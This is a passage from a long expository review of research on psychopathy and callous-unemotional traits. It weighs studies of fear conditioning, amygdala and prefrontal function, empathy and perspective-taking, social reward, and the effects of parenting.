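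Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, avoided the second problem by comparing 19 psychopathic men with 31 other men in the same Wisconsin prison. Each man saw two abstract images five times, and one of them always ended with a shock. The psychopathic men learned which image predicted the shock and sweated at it about as much as the other men did, and their left amygdala responded more strongly. Lykken's theory should apply best to psychopathic men with low anxiety, but the ten with low anxiety tended to sweat more at the image than the nine with high anxiety, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

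The normal results may be partly due to how Schultz and his co-authors set the shocks. Before the experiment, they adjusted the shock for each prisoner until he rated it as painful but tolerable. If psychopathic men mind pain less, they would have received stronger shocks, which would have hidden their weak reaction. The experiment is therefore better evidence against slow learning than against a weak reaction.

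*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12 studies of 1,112 male offenders. The studies measured sweating, heart rate, brain activity or how strongly the men startled at a sudden noise. Offenders with higher scores on the interpersonal and affective parts of Hare's checklist reacted less to threats (correlation −0.22). Scores on the lifestyle and antisocial parts (−0.005, from nine of the studies) and total scores (−0.05) were unrelated to the reaction.

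This could explain some of the conflicting results, because researchers usually select psychopathic men by their total score. Of the two invented prisoners who scored 30, only prisoner A, the cold and charming liar, would probably react weakly. But a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences between offenders, so many cold, manipulative men must react normally. Small studies will often miss a link of this size. Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, tested 14 violent offenders and found weaker conditioning in those with higher affective scores. Kozhuharova and colleagues list the study's correlation between conditioning and the combined interpersonal and affective score as negative but not significant.

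### Attention and felt fear

Some psychologists doubt that the problem is emotional at all. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, a 2025 study, summarizes their view that psychopathic people react weakly to threats because they don't process them properly in the first place. Joseph Newman, an American psychologist, and his colleagues tested this in 2010 with 125 prisoners, who saw colored letters and knew that one color could be followed by a shock. The psychopathic prisoners startled as much as the others when their task was to name the color, but less when they had to attend to something else about the letters.

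If this is right, a psychopathic man can react normally to a threat he is attending to, but he is unusually good at ignoring a threat unrelated to what he is doing. This doesn't fully explain the Tübingen result, because those men had paid enough attention to learn which faces meant pain. The idea resembles Dadds's suggestion that callous boys miss fear in others because they don't look at other people's eyes.

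Sweating and startling are also distinct from feeling afraid. Kozhuharova and colleagues describe an earlier review that examined automatic responses to threat separately from conscious fear. The evidence that psychopathic people have weak automatic responses was fairly good, but the evidence that they feel less fear was much less convincing. In Tübingen, the psychopathic men gave normal ratings of how aroused they felt.

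Psychopathic people may also mind being afraid less than others do. The 2025 study found that people with more psychopathic traits were more drawn to frightening material and judged it in ways that suggested they enjoyed it. In this respect they may be more like people who love scary movies than like Byrnes, who compared their indifference to his own lack of enthusiasm for such films. A child who enjoys being frightened would learn little from discipline that relies on fear, even if her body reacted strongly.

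### Conditioning at three and crime at 23

Adults who condition poorly may do so because of drugs, prison or the life they have led. Yu Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2010 study by using data from early childhood. In the early 1970s, researchers in Mauritius had played two tones to nearly 1,800 three-year-olds, one of them followed by a loud, unpleasant noise, and measured how much the children sweated. Gao's team checked court records 20 years later and found that 137 of the children had since committed serious crimes. They compared them with 274 others of the same sex and ethnic group who had grown up with similar levels of social adversity. At three, the comparison children had on average sweated more at the tone that signaled the noise than at the other tone, while the future offenders on average had not.

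Gao told ABC News, in *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals*, that some people with poor fear conditioning don't become criminals and some criminals had conditioned normally. Medical Xpress' *Fearless kids more likely to be adult criminals* (2009) wrongly reported that none of the offenders had shown a normal fear response at three, when their response was weaker only on average.

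The study shows that the difference came before the crimes, which experiments on prisoners can't do. But conviction is a good proxy only for the reckless, lawbreaking side of psychopathy, which Kozhuharova and her co-authors found to be unrelated to threat responses. The two findings are compatible, because everyone in Kozhuharova's samples was an offender, so they can't show whether weak conditioning makes someone more likely to offend at all. Poor conditioning could increase the risk of crime in many people, only a few of whom are callous.

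### Learning what not to do

Passive avoidance is learning to hold back from an action that brings punishment, such as reaching for a toy. This is harder than merely expecting something bad, because the child has to resist something she wants. Lykken tested passive avoidance with a maze of 20 steps. At each step, one of four choices was correct, and one of the three wrong choices also gave the participant a shock. None of the wrong choices helped him get through the maze, so only dislike of the shock gave him a reason to avoid that one in particular. The psychopathic participants learned the correct route as quickly as the others but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

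In 1986, Newman and David Kosson published a variation in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*. Sixty prisoners had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. When they could win money by responding correctly and lose it by responding wrongly, the psychopathic prisoners failed to hold back more often than the others. When they could only lose money, the two groups did equally well. The psychopathic prisoners could therefore learn from punishment, at least when no reward distracted them. If they had been generally unable to learn from punishment, or had not minded it, they should have done worse in both versions.

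Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested whether the size of the punishment affected learning. They gave 19 psychopathic men and 21 comparison men a game with eight numbers. Each number appeared on the screen ten times, and each time the man could press a key or do nothing. Four of the numbers won him 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points if he pressed, and the other four lost him the same amounts. He had to learn by pressing which numbers won points and which lost them.

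Both groups missed fewer winning numbers as the prize grew, so the psychopathic men could learn and cared enough about points to try. But they pressed the losing numbers more often than the comparison men did. The comparison men made fewer of these mistakes as the loss grew, while the psychopathic men were about as likely to press a number that lost them 2,000 points as one that lost them very few.

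Neither slow learning nor a weak reaction would predict this result. The table below applies the rule from the toy-grabbing example to this game. It shows how many points a player would expect to lose from each number after pressing it five times, if he had the same learning rate and strength of reaction as the three children.

| Player | 700-point loss | 1,400-point loss | 2,000-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
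| Typical | 471 | 941 | 1,345 |
| Slow learner | 67 | 135 | 192 |
| Weak reaction | 94 | 188 | 269 |

Every player expects nearly three times as much harm from the number with the largest loss as from the one with the smallest of these losses, so each should press it less often. But the slow learner and the player with the weak reaction expect little harm from any of these numbers, so ordinary carelessness could hide the differences in how often they press them. If carelessness did not hide such differences in the psychopathic men, they must have registered that a number was bad without registering how bad.

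A later study with the same game, *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, did not reproduce the pattern. It compared violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, some of whom also had psychopathy, with men who had no record of offending. Both groups of offenders tended to press losing numbers more often than the non-offenders, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and psychopathy made no clear difference. The size of the loss had no detectable effect in any group, including the non-offenders. If ordinary men can also ignore the size of a loss in this game, the same result in Blair's psychopathic men is weaker evidence about psychopathy than it seemed.

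### Separating slow learning from a weak reaction

Researchers can try to distinguish slow learning from a weak reaction by fitting a mathematical model to each person's choices. They start with guesses at his learning rate and sensitivity to punishment. The model uses these to calculate how bad each number should seem to him before each choice, and from that, the probability that he will press. The researchers then adjust both guesses to make his actual choices as probable as possible under the model.

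This works poorly in a short game. The slow learner and the child with the weak reaction were still indistinguishable after ten episodes, and Blair's game allows at most ten for each number. Most players get fewer, because a player learns nothing about a number when he doesn't press. The two kinds of player differ slightly before the tenth episode, but a few careless presses could hide the difference.

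*The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes several attempts at such modeling. In one, a simulated learner with weakened links between signals and punishments performed much like psychopathic offenders. Weak links could therefore explain the offenders' performance, but a learner that formed normal links and gave punishment less weight might have performed the same way. Another study scanned adolescents with conduct problems while they learned when to respond. A model estimated how valuable each response should have seemed to them, and their brain activity followed these estimates less closely than other adolescents' did. This also fits either explanation, since caring less about an outcome and learning less about it should both weaken the brain signal.

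Experiments on rats suggest that punishment may also fail because the individual doesn't learn which action leads to it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, studied rats that kept pressing a lever for food although it sometimes led to a shock. These rats disliked the shock as much as the others did and weren't greedier for food, but they hadn't learned that pressing the lever caused the shock. A child could likewise hate being shouted at and still not connect the shouting with what she had just done. Her parents could then help by making the connection more obvious, whereas harsher punishment would only make her more miserable.

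### Responses to frightened faces

Other people's distress is central to Blair's theory, but the experiments with shocks and points leave it out. To study responses to this distress, researchers have shown frightened faces to children in brain scanners. The scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, which track the activity of nearby brain cells.

In 2008, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 12 children and adolescents who had conduct problems and CU traits with 12 who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 12 who had no diagnosis. The amygdala responded less to frightened faces in the callous group than in the other two, but its response to angry and neutral faces was not reduced. Alice Jones and colleagues reported a similar result in 2009 when they compared 17 boys who had conduct problems and CU traits with 13 ordinary boys.

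In 2012, Essi Viding and colleagues showed boys frightened faces for about a sixtieth of a second each, immediately covering each one with a calm face so that the boys weren't aware of seeing the frightened one. Boys with conduct problems and high CU traits had a weaker response in the right amygdala than boys with conduct problems and low CU traits. The difference is therefore linked to callousness rather than bad behavior. The boys had no time to decide to ignore the frightened face or to look away from it, so neither can explain the difference.

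These studies support the idea that callous children react weakly to other people's fear, and Blair's original theory would predict the separate result for frightened faces. But each study included fewer than 50 children. The amygdala also responds to many kinds of new and important things, so a weak response doesn't establish that other people's fear bothered these children less.

The evidence from adults is weaker. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, a 2024 study, measured how quickly 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 other offenders responded to faces. The psychopathic men had no particular difficulty with frightened faces. If the two groups reacted to the different expressions in the same way, the data were about five times as likely as if they didn't.

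Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 brain-scanning studies of adults, with tasks ranging from judging moral questions to looking at pictures of drugs. Psychopathy was associated with more activity in the right amygdala. An earlier meta-analysis had found less activity there, and Deming and Koenigs confirmed none of its findings.

The analysis included only studies that had searched the whole brain. It excluded another 68 that had looked only at areas chosen in advance, often the amygdala. Such studies are better at detecting a small difference in the chosen area, but they also give researchers more chances to find what they expect. Excluding them reduces bias toward the amygdala but also leaves out some of the evidence about it. The only fear-conditioning study among the 25 included was Schultz and colleagues' study, which found an unusually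 strong amygdala response; the Tübingen study was not included. The analysis is good evidence that psychopathic adults don't have generally underactive amygdalas, but much weaker evidence about how their amygdalas respond to a threat or a frightened face.

### The size of the amygdala

Studies of brain structure avoid the problem of choosing a task, since the person only has to lie still, but each scan allows dozens of comparisons, which is a problem of its own. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, examined how often reviews of this research mentioned null findings. Larsen reported that 64 percent of the findings in 38 original studies of psychopathic adults were null. In 45 reviews of these studies, only 9 percent of the findings mentioned were null.

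Jalava and his co-authors also counted the results for the amygdala, in case the reviewers had skipped only areas that nobody expected to matter. The original studies contained 13 results. Six showed no difference, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two were harder to classify. The reviews cited amygdala findings 116 times, but only three of those citations were to null results. Someone who read only the reviews would have concluded that almost every study had found an abnormal amygdala, although only about half of them had.

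This is strong evidence that reviewers were selective. But if there were no real differences and researchers reported every result, about 5 percent of comparisons would be significant by chance, and 36 percent were. Unpublished null results could explain some of the excess. Small studies of a slight but real difference would also produce a mix of positive and null results.

The largest recent study of young people found slight differences in brain structure. Gao, Staginnus and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical structure and subcortical volumes in conduct disorder*, combined scans from 15 groups around the world, covering 1,185 participants with conduct disorder and 1,253 without. Those with conduct disorder had smaller amygdalas, by 0.13 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant with the disorder would have a smaller amygdala than a randomly chosen participant without it about 54 percent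 of the time. The thalamus and hippocampus, which researchers don't generally consider the basis of conscience, differed by about as much. The brain's outer layer had a smaller surface area in 26 regions, by at most 0.26 standard deviations.

Few differences appeared between participants with high and low CU traits. Those with high CU traits differed from ordinary participants in more parts of the brain, but this is a weaker finding than a direct difference between the high and low groups would have been. Smaller studies have found differences in opposite directions. *Prefrontal cortex structural and developmental associations with callous-unemotional traits and aggression*, a 2024 study of 54 young people, linked higher CU traits to a larger anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in emotion and self-control. *Alterations in Region‐Specific Gray Matter Volume Underlying Callous Unemotional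 Traits in Adolescents* (2025) cites other studies that found this area to be smaller.

The cause of these differences is also uncertain. Stephane De Brito of the University of Birmingham told Medical Xpress (2024) that he suspects maltreatment and other early adversity play an important part. If so, a smaller amygdala could result from the upbringing many young offenders have had, and wouldn't help explain callousness in children from ordinary homes.

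### People without a working amygdala

If a faulty amygdala makes people callous, losing it altogether should make them very callous. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists several similarities between psychopathic people and patients with damaged amygdalas. Studies have found that both groups startle less at threats, sweat less before something unpleasant, respond poorly to conditioning and have trouble recognizing fear in faces.

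The best-known patient is an American woman known as S.M., whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of her brain by a rare genetic disease. In a conditioning experiment published in 1995, she could say which signal came before a loud noise, but she didn't sweat when that signal appeared. The psychopathic men in Tübingen responded in much the same way. When researchers later took S.M. to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, she was curious and wanted to touch them.

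S.M. isn't psychopathic, however. She is friendly and trusting, feels sadness and anger, and is known for walking into danger rather than for harming people. Her case is strong evidence that a person can lack almost all ordinary fear, and fail to learn to associate cues with fear, without becoming cold. This fits Kochanska's finding that fearless children can develop a conscience.

A defender of Blair can reply that S.M.'s disease probably destroyed her amygdala gradually, and perhaps not until late childhood. By then she might already have learned to find other people's distress unpleasant, and the rest of her brain could have kept what she had learned. On this account, only someone who lacked a working amygdala from infancy would fail to acquire moral values. Blair also thinks psychopathy impairs only some of the amygdala's functions, and partial impairment could have effects that total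 loss doesn't. Both replies could be right, but then finding a psychopathic person with a healthy amygdala, or a kind person without one, would not clearly count against the theory.

The feeling of fear doesn't seem to depend entirely on the amygdala either. In 2013, researchers asked S.M. and two other patients with similar damage to inhale air containing a high level of carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked. S.M. can therefore feel terror when the cause is inside her body, but she doesn't become afraid of dangers she sees.

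### Prefrontal damage in infancy

A 1999 study by Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa comes closer to the problem of people who fail to acquire moral values despite an ordinary upbringing. It described two adults, a woman and a man, who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, in early childhood. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumor from the man when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable, middle-class homes with educated parents, and their brothers and sisters developed normally.

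The two patients both stole and lied from an early age, and neither showed much guilt. Punishment at home and at school had no lasting effect. Each had a child as a young adult and took little care of it. Both had normal intelligence but couldn't plan ahead or keep a job, and their parents continued to support them.

People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave irresponsibly, but they can usually still explain what someone ought to do, which these two could not do well. When Anderson and his colleagues gave them moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, they answered mostly in terms of whether he would get into trouble, as young children tend to. Yet punishment had done little to guide their own behavior. In a card game, they kept choosing from packs that lost them money, and they did not start to sweat before risky choices, which most people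 come to do.

Two cases can't establish how often such damage has these effects. But the contrast with adult patients suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps people acquire moral knowledge in childhood, and that an adult can keep some of that knowledge after losing the ability to use it. The cases also show that good parents can fail to teach moral values to one child, while succeeding with the others, because that child has a brain injury.

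Unlike these two patients, most psychopathic people have no obvious brain injury and can usually state the moral rules that the patients struggled to apply. The patients were impulsive and rather inept, with little of the charm or calculated manipulation that Hare's checklist measures. Their aimlessness resembles that of Cleckley's young woman, but she could talk convincingly about right and wrong.

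## Understanding other minds without being moved by them

Cleckley's young woman talked her way into one job after another, which would have been hard without some idea of what employers wanted to hear. Clinicians often describe psychopathic people as good at working out what others think but indifferent to how they feel. Researchers have tested both parts of this description and found stronger evidence for the indifference than for the skill.

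### Boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 English schoolboys aged 9 to 16. Teachers had rated 21 of them high on both CU traits and conduct problems, a group the study describes as having psychopathic tendencies. Another 23 had conduct problems without high CU traits, 21 had autism, and 31 were ordinary boys for comparison.

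One test of understanding was a story about a boy and a girl who have some chocolate to share. The boy hides it in his bag when he thinks she can't see him, but she is watching through the window. Participants had to say where the boy thinks she will look, which requires working out his mistaken belief about what she believes. In a harder test, they watched cartoons in which two triangles moved as if, for example, one were tricking the other, and described what had happened.

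To measure caring, the researchers asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy to get something they wanted. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than ordinary boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. The autistic boys did not differ significantly from ordinary boys on either question. The boys also rated how strongly they would feel various emotions.

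| Average score (maximum) | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems only | Autism | Ordinary boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate story (14) | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Triangle cartoons (20) | 12.3 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Own fear (4) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Own guilt (4) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on the chocolate story, but the story was too easy to show much, since even the autistic boys averaged over 13 out of 14. On the triangle cartoons, only the gap between the autistic and the ordinary boys was statistically significant. But the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the ordinary boys, which put them closer to the autistic boys than to the ordinary ones. With groups this small, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance, although the lower average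 IQ of the boys with psychopathic tendencies (87, against 100 for the ordinary boys) may explain some of the gap. The study is good evidence that these boys can reason about beliefs, but it doesn't establish that they do so as well as other boys.

The findings on caring rely on the boys' own reports, and some boys may have wanted to seem tough. Boys with conduct problems alone might have had the same wish, yet they didn't differ significantly from ordinary boys. But their conduct problems were less severe, which could explain part of the contrast.

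Later research supports the comparison with autism better for cognitive empathy than for emotional empathy. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, a 2026 study, reports that researchers consistently find weaker cognitive empathy in autistic people but disagree about emotional empathy, with some finding less than usual and others as much or more. They disagree partly because "emotional empathy" can mean either feeling sorry for someone or becoming upset oneself. A boy who is overwhelmed by his sister's crying may leave the room and look as if he doesn't care.

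Psychopathy and autism aren't opposite ends of one scale. Jones and her co-authors describe an earlier study of autistic boys with behavior problems, some of whom also had psychopathic tendencies. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had trouble with both kinds of empathy, while the others had trouble only with the cognitive kind.

### Where understanding is also weaker

Psychopathic adults have done well on several tests of mind-reading. In one, published by Richell and colleagues in 2003, participants saw photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. Jones and colleagues cite this and two other studies as evidence that adults with psychopathy can take another person's perspective. But because the photographs show only the eyes, the test wouldn't detect the failure to look at other people's eyes that Dadds suspected in callous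 boys.

Psychopathic people do worse on other tests. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dawel and colleagues found that they have difficulty recognizing emotions in faces and voices, and that this difficulty extends well beyond fear and sadness. Jones and her co-authors also cite evidence that children with high CU traits are worse at explaining why characters in stories feel as they do. In another study they cite, parents' ratings indicated that callous boys under nine had trouble both identifying feelings and caring about them. That study's title, *Learning to "talk the talk"*, suggests that callous boys later learn to identify feelings without learning to care about them.

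Psychopathic people have reduced cognitive empathy in some respects. They seem to have more trouble understanding other people's feelings than their beliefs, perhaps because a person who is seldom afraid has less experience to draw on when someone else is. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a 2021 review, describes the evidence on inferring emotions as mixed. Several studies found no substantial difficulty in psychopathic adults or callous children. In others, participants answered correctly but showed unusual brain activity. For example, *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* compared 11 psychopathic prisoners with 18 other people. The prisoners did as well overall, but their amygdalas were less active while they worked out what someone was feeling.

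They may have reached the answers by reasoning, where other people rely partly on their own reactions. However, the 2021 review points out that a similar study of callous adolescents measured brain activity over the whole of each trial, so the weak response could have come from seeing the picture rather than from judging what the person in it felt.

These difficulties probably don't apply to everyone with a high checklist score. A recent meta-analysis, cited in the 2024 study *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, links problems with empathy mainly to the callous and mean side of psychopathy. Prisoner B, who scored 30 mostly for recklessness and crime, might understand and share other people's feelings about as well as anyone.

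### Taking another person's view without being asked

Researchers who test mind-reading usually tell participants to work out what someone else is thinking, but people seldom get such instructions in everyday life. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues at Yale tested whether 106 men in a high-security prison took another person's perspective when they had no reason to.

In one trial, a prisoner learns that he must answer from his own point of view, and sees the number two. He then sees a picture of a cartoon man, dressed as an inmate, standing in the middle of a room and facing one wall. One dot is on the wall in front of the cartoon man and another is on the wall behind him. The prisoner must say as quickly as he can whether he sees two dots. The correct answer is yes, regardless of what the cartoon man sees. Most people are still slower in this case than when both dots are in front of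 the cartoon man, apparently because they can't help registering that he sees only one.

Suppose a prisoner takes 0.70 seconds when the views differ and 0.65 seconds when they match. The interference from the cartoon man's view is then 0.05 seconds. Because the measure is a difference between two times, the prisoner's general speed doesn't matter. In other trials, he must answer from the cartoon man's point of view, and his own view interferes.

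The higher a prisoner scored on Hare's checklist, the less the cartoon man's view interfered with his answers about his own view. When prisoners answered for the cartoon man, their own view interfered to the same degree whatever their score. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that even psychopathic prisoners could accurately take the cartoon man's view when asked. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, concluded that they consider other people's thoughts only when it serves a goal. *The Atlantic* (2018) adds that prisoners less affected by the cartoon man's view tended to have more assault charges.

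Less interference made these men better at the task when they answered for themselves, which supports Byrnes's objection to the word "deficit". A man with the same trait might push past someone in a prison corridor without registering how it looks to the other person.

Researchers dispute whether the task measures mind-reading. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that an arrow in place of the cartoon man can have a similar effect. If so, people may just be looking where he points. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, likewise found as much interference without another person as with one. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* questions whether people take another's view automatically. Drayton's prisoners may therefore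 have been good at ignoring a pointer, which has little to do with indifference to people. Repeating the prisoners' test with an arrow in place of the cartoon man would help to settle this.

### The ability and the propensity to empathize

Seeing what another person sees is very different from sharing their pain. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues studied something closer to sharing pain, after the Dutch authorities agreed to transport 18 psychopathic offenders from secure institutions to a brain scanner in Groningen. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the three-part experiment.

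The offenders and a comparison group first watched short films of one hand caressing, hurting, rejecting or neutrally touching another. The researchers told them to watch as they would watch a favorite film. They then showed the films again and asked the men to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, they did similar things to the men's own hands to find out which brain areas responded when the men themselves were touched or hurt.

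These parts of the brain were less active in the psychopathic men than in the others during the first viewing. During the second, when the men were trying to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Keysers and Gazzola therefore distinguish the ability to empathize from the propensity to do it, and suggest that psychopathic people have "a reduced propensity to empathize" but can still do it when they try.

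The distinction would explain how someone can be callous towards a victim and sensitive to the moods of a person he wants to seduce. But the University of Groningen (2013) cautions that nobody knows whether psychopathic people turn their empathy on and off to suit the occasion. The men always watched the films without instructions first, so familiarity could have contributed to the change. More importantly, a man who vividly imagines a slap on his own hand knows how it feels but may be content that someone else received it, and the scans can't distinguish this from sympathy.

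A larger experiment the same year gave a different result. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. The prisoners looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. The highly psychopathic men responded much as the others did when they imagined their own pain. When imagining another person's pain, men with higher interpersonal and affective scores showed a weaker response in the amygdala and in the insula, an area involved in feeling pain and disgust.

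Among the most psychopathic men, those who scored higher on these traits also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, when they imagined another person in pain. Some of them may have enjoyed the thought, but this evidence is weak because the area also responds to things that are surprising or important without being rewarding.

Decety and colleagues had far more participants than Meffert, and they compared prisoners with other prisoners. But they asked the men to imagine an injury, which a man can do without trying to feel it, whereas Meffert's participants did try. Highly psychopathic offenders can also increase their brain's response to unpleasant pictures when researchers ask them to, although the pictures don't necessarily show anyone suffering. The ability to respond probably survives in part, but it is unclear how much of it extends to being bothered by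 someone else's pain.

### Attention fixed on a goal

Newman's theory about attention could explain why people might not use an ability they have. If psychopathic people miss threats that are unrelated to their goal, they may miss other people's fear in the same way. A thief intent on a handbag would barely notice its owner's distress, rather than notice it and decide it was unimportant. A con man, by contrast, would read his victim closely because his plan depends on it.

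*Impaired Integration* (Michels, 2016) describes how the theory has since changed. In a later version, a bottleneck in attention lets through little except what serves the person's goal. In 2015, Newman, Hamilton and Hiatt Racer broadened the theory further, placing the problem in how the brain combines different kinds of information. This version can cover problems with emotion as well as attention, but its breadth makes it harder to refute.

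The theory explains why the cartoon man's view barely interfered with the psychopathic prisoners' answers, and it would explain this even if he only directed attention as an arrow would. It doesn't explain why their own view interfered as much as anyone's when they had to answer for him. If they were good at shutting out whatever was irrelevant to the task, they should have shut out their own view too. Newman could answer that the prisoners had to look at the dots anyway, so their own view was harder to ignore.

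Meffert's first result is a bigger problem for the theory. The men only had to watch the films, so no other goal competed for their attention, but their response was still weak.

### Unable to feel, not attending, or never rewarded for attending

Byrnes has suggested another reason why psychopathic people seldom take other people's perspectives, though he isn't confident in it. Most children find it rewarding to think about what other people think and feel, so they do it constantly until it becomes a habit. A child who finds little reward in it won't form the habit. This lack of reward resembles the low affiliation in Waller and Wagner's model.

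Byrnes thinks such a child's reaction to other people is also weak in itself. But a child could react normally when she notices someone's distress and still seldom notice it, because she never got into the habit of paying attention to people.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Participants would watch a stranger receive mild electric shocks while researchers measured how much the participants sweated and how much of their own pay they would anonymously give up to stop the shocks. They would watch under three conditions: while doing an unrelated task, while doing nothing else, and while reporting how much each shock seemed to hurt. The researchers would then pay participants for several weeks to notice how other people felt, stop paying them, and repeat the condition with no other task. The table shows how psychopathic participants would react under each explanation.

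| Explanation | Busy with a task | Nothing else to do | Reporting the pain | Nothing else to do, after paid practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can't feel it | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| A goal shuts it out | Weak | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| They never formed the habit of noticing | Weak | Weak | Normal | Normal, at least for a while |

The anonymous payments matter because a man can imagine another person's pain without minding it, and might give up money in public to look kind. If the habit lapsed soon after the practice ended, this would suggest he still didn't find noticing other people's feelings rewarding in itself.

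Existing studies fill in only parts of the table. The psychopathic men in Meffert's study responded weakly when they just watched and almost normally when they tried to empathize, which fits a missing habit best. The results of Decety and colleagues fit an inability to feel, as does the weak response of the callous boys in Viding's study to frightened faces that appeared too briefly for them to notice. But all this evidence comes from brain scans, and none of these researchers measured whether people would give anything up to help. If psychopathy is several conditions, each explanation may be true of some people.

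### What psychopathic people enjoy in others

These explanations all concern a reaction that psychopathic people rarely or never have. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) studied what such people enjoy about other people's company. They gave two questionnaires to 505 people online, most of them American. One measured psychopathic traits, and the other measured how much people enjoyed things such as embarrassing others or treating them fairly.

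People with more psychopathic traits reported more enjoyment of callous behavior (correlation 0.70) and less enjoyment of kindness (−0.45). When the researchers repeated the test with 110 men in London, most of them students, the link with callous enjoyment remained strong (0.58), but the link with kindness was much weaker (−0.19) and no longer statistically significant. The affective traits alone were still significantly linked to less enjoyment of kindness (−0.26).

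Foulkes and her co-authors describe this as an "inverted" pattern, in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not, but the correlations would look the same if everyone disliked embarrassing others and people with psychopathic traits disliked it less. Part of the correlation also comes from overlap between the two questionnaires, since one covers manipulating people and the other covers enjoying it.

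Even so, some people evidently enjoy treating others badly, and a weak reaction to distress can't explain that by itself. The researchers suggest that the pleasure may come from power rather than from the victim's pain. This would fit the finding that boys with psychopathic tendencies cared more than others about being the boss. In the earlier example, the girl with the weak reaction didn't take a toy worth +0.1 because the boy's crying was worth −0.2 to her. If getting her way over him is worth another +0.2, she will take the toy.

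People with psychopathic traits may also value approval. The men in London pressed a key as fast as they could to win either pound signs or Facebook's thumbs-up symbol. Men with more of the interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, tended to press faster for the thumbs-up relative to the pound sign (correlations of about 0.3). This is weak evidence, because neither symbol was worth anything and the traits did not predict speed for either symbol on its own.

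Foulkes and her co-authors cite a study in which people with more psychopathic traits reported more public acts of kindness but fewer anonymous ones. These people may want others to think well of them, or may have learned that a good reputation is useful, without getting much from the kindness itself.

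## Punishment, warmth and treatment

If callous children can't learn from ordinary discipline, how their parents discipline them should make little difference to their behavior. Wootton, Frick and colleagues tested this in *Ineffective Parenting and Childhood Conduct Problems* (1997), a study of 166 children aged 6 to 13 in Alabama, most of them patients at a mental health clinic. They asked the children's mothers or other female caregivers how often they praised the child, joined in the child's activities, left the child unsupervised, failed to carry out a threatened punishment, and hit the child. They also telephoned the caregivers several times to ask how often most of these things had happened in the past three days.

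Among children with lower CU traits, worse parenting was associated with more conduct problems. The association was clear in the telephone interviews (standardized coefficient 0.47) but fell just short of significance in the questionnaire (0.21). Children with high CU traits had many conduct problems regardless of how they were parented. For them, worse parenting was associated with slightly fewer problems (−0.14 and −0.33), but neither coefficient differed significantly from zero.

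Blair cites this study as evidence that callous children don't respond to parents who appeal to their empathy, but Wootton and her colleagues didn't ask whether parents talked to children about a victim's feelings. They also combined praise, supervision and smacking into one overall score, which could hide the effect of any one of them. They looked for signs that very good parenting protected callous children and found none. However, nearly all of their callous children came from the clinic, and callous children whose parents had kept them out of trouble would have been less likely to be there. They acknowledge that they might have needed more children from outside the clinic to detect such an effect.

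### Harshness and warmth

Pasalich, Dadds and colleagues (2011), in *Do callous-unemotional traits moderate the relative importance of parental coercion versus warmth*, measured coercion and warmth separately in the families of 95 boys aged 4 to 12 with conduct problems. They watched the boys interact with their families and scored how coercive the parents were. They also asked each parent to talk about the boy for five minutes and scored how warmly the parent spoke.

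Coercive parenting was more closely linked to bad behavior in the less callous boys, as Wootton's results would suggest, but warmth was more closely linked to good behavior in the more callous boys. Parenting therefore seemed to matter for callous boys too. Wootton's overall score may have missed this because much of it concerned discipline.

The result doesn't show that warmth improved the boys' behavior, because a mother may speak more warmly about a son who has been behaving well. This could also explain why the link was stronger for callous boys. If an affectionate boy hits his sister and is sorry afterwards, his mother still has reasons to speak fondly of him. A callous boy gives his mother fewer such reasons, so her warmth may depend more on how he behaves.

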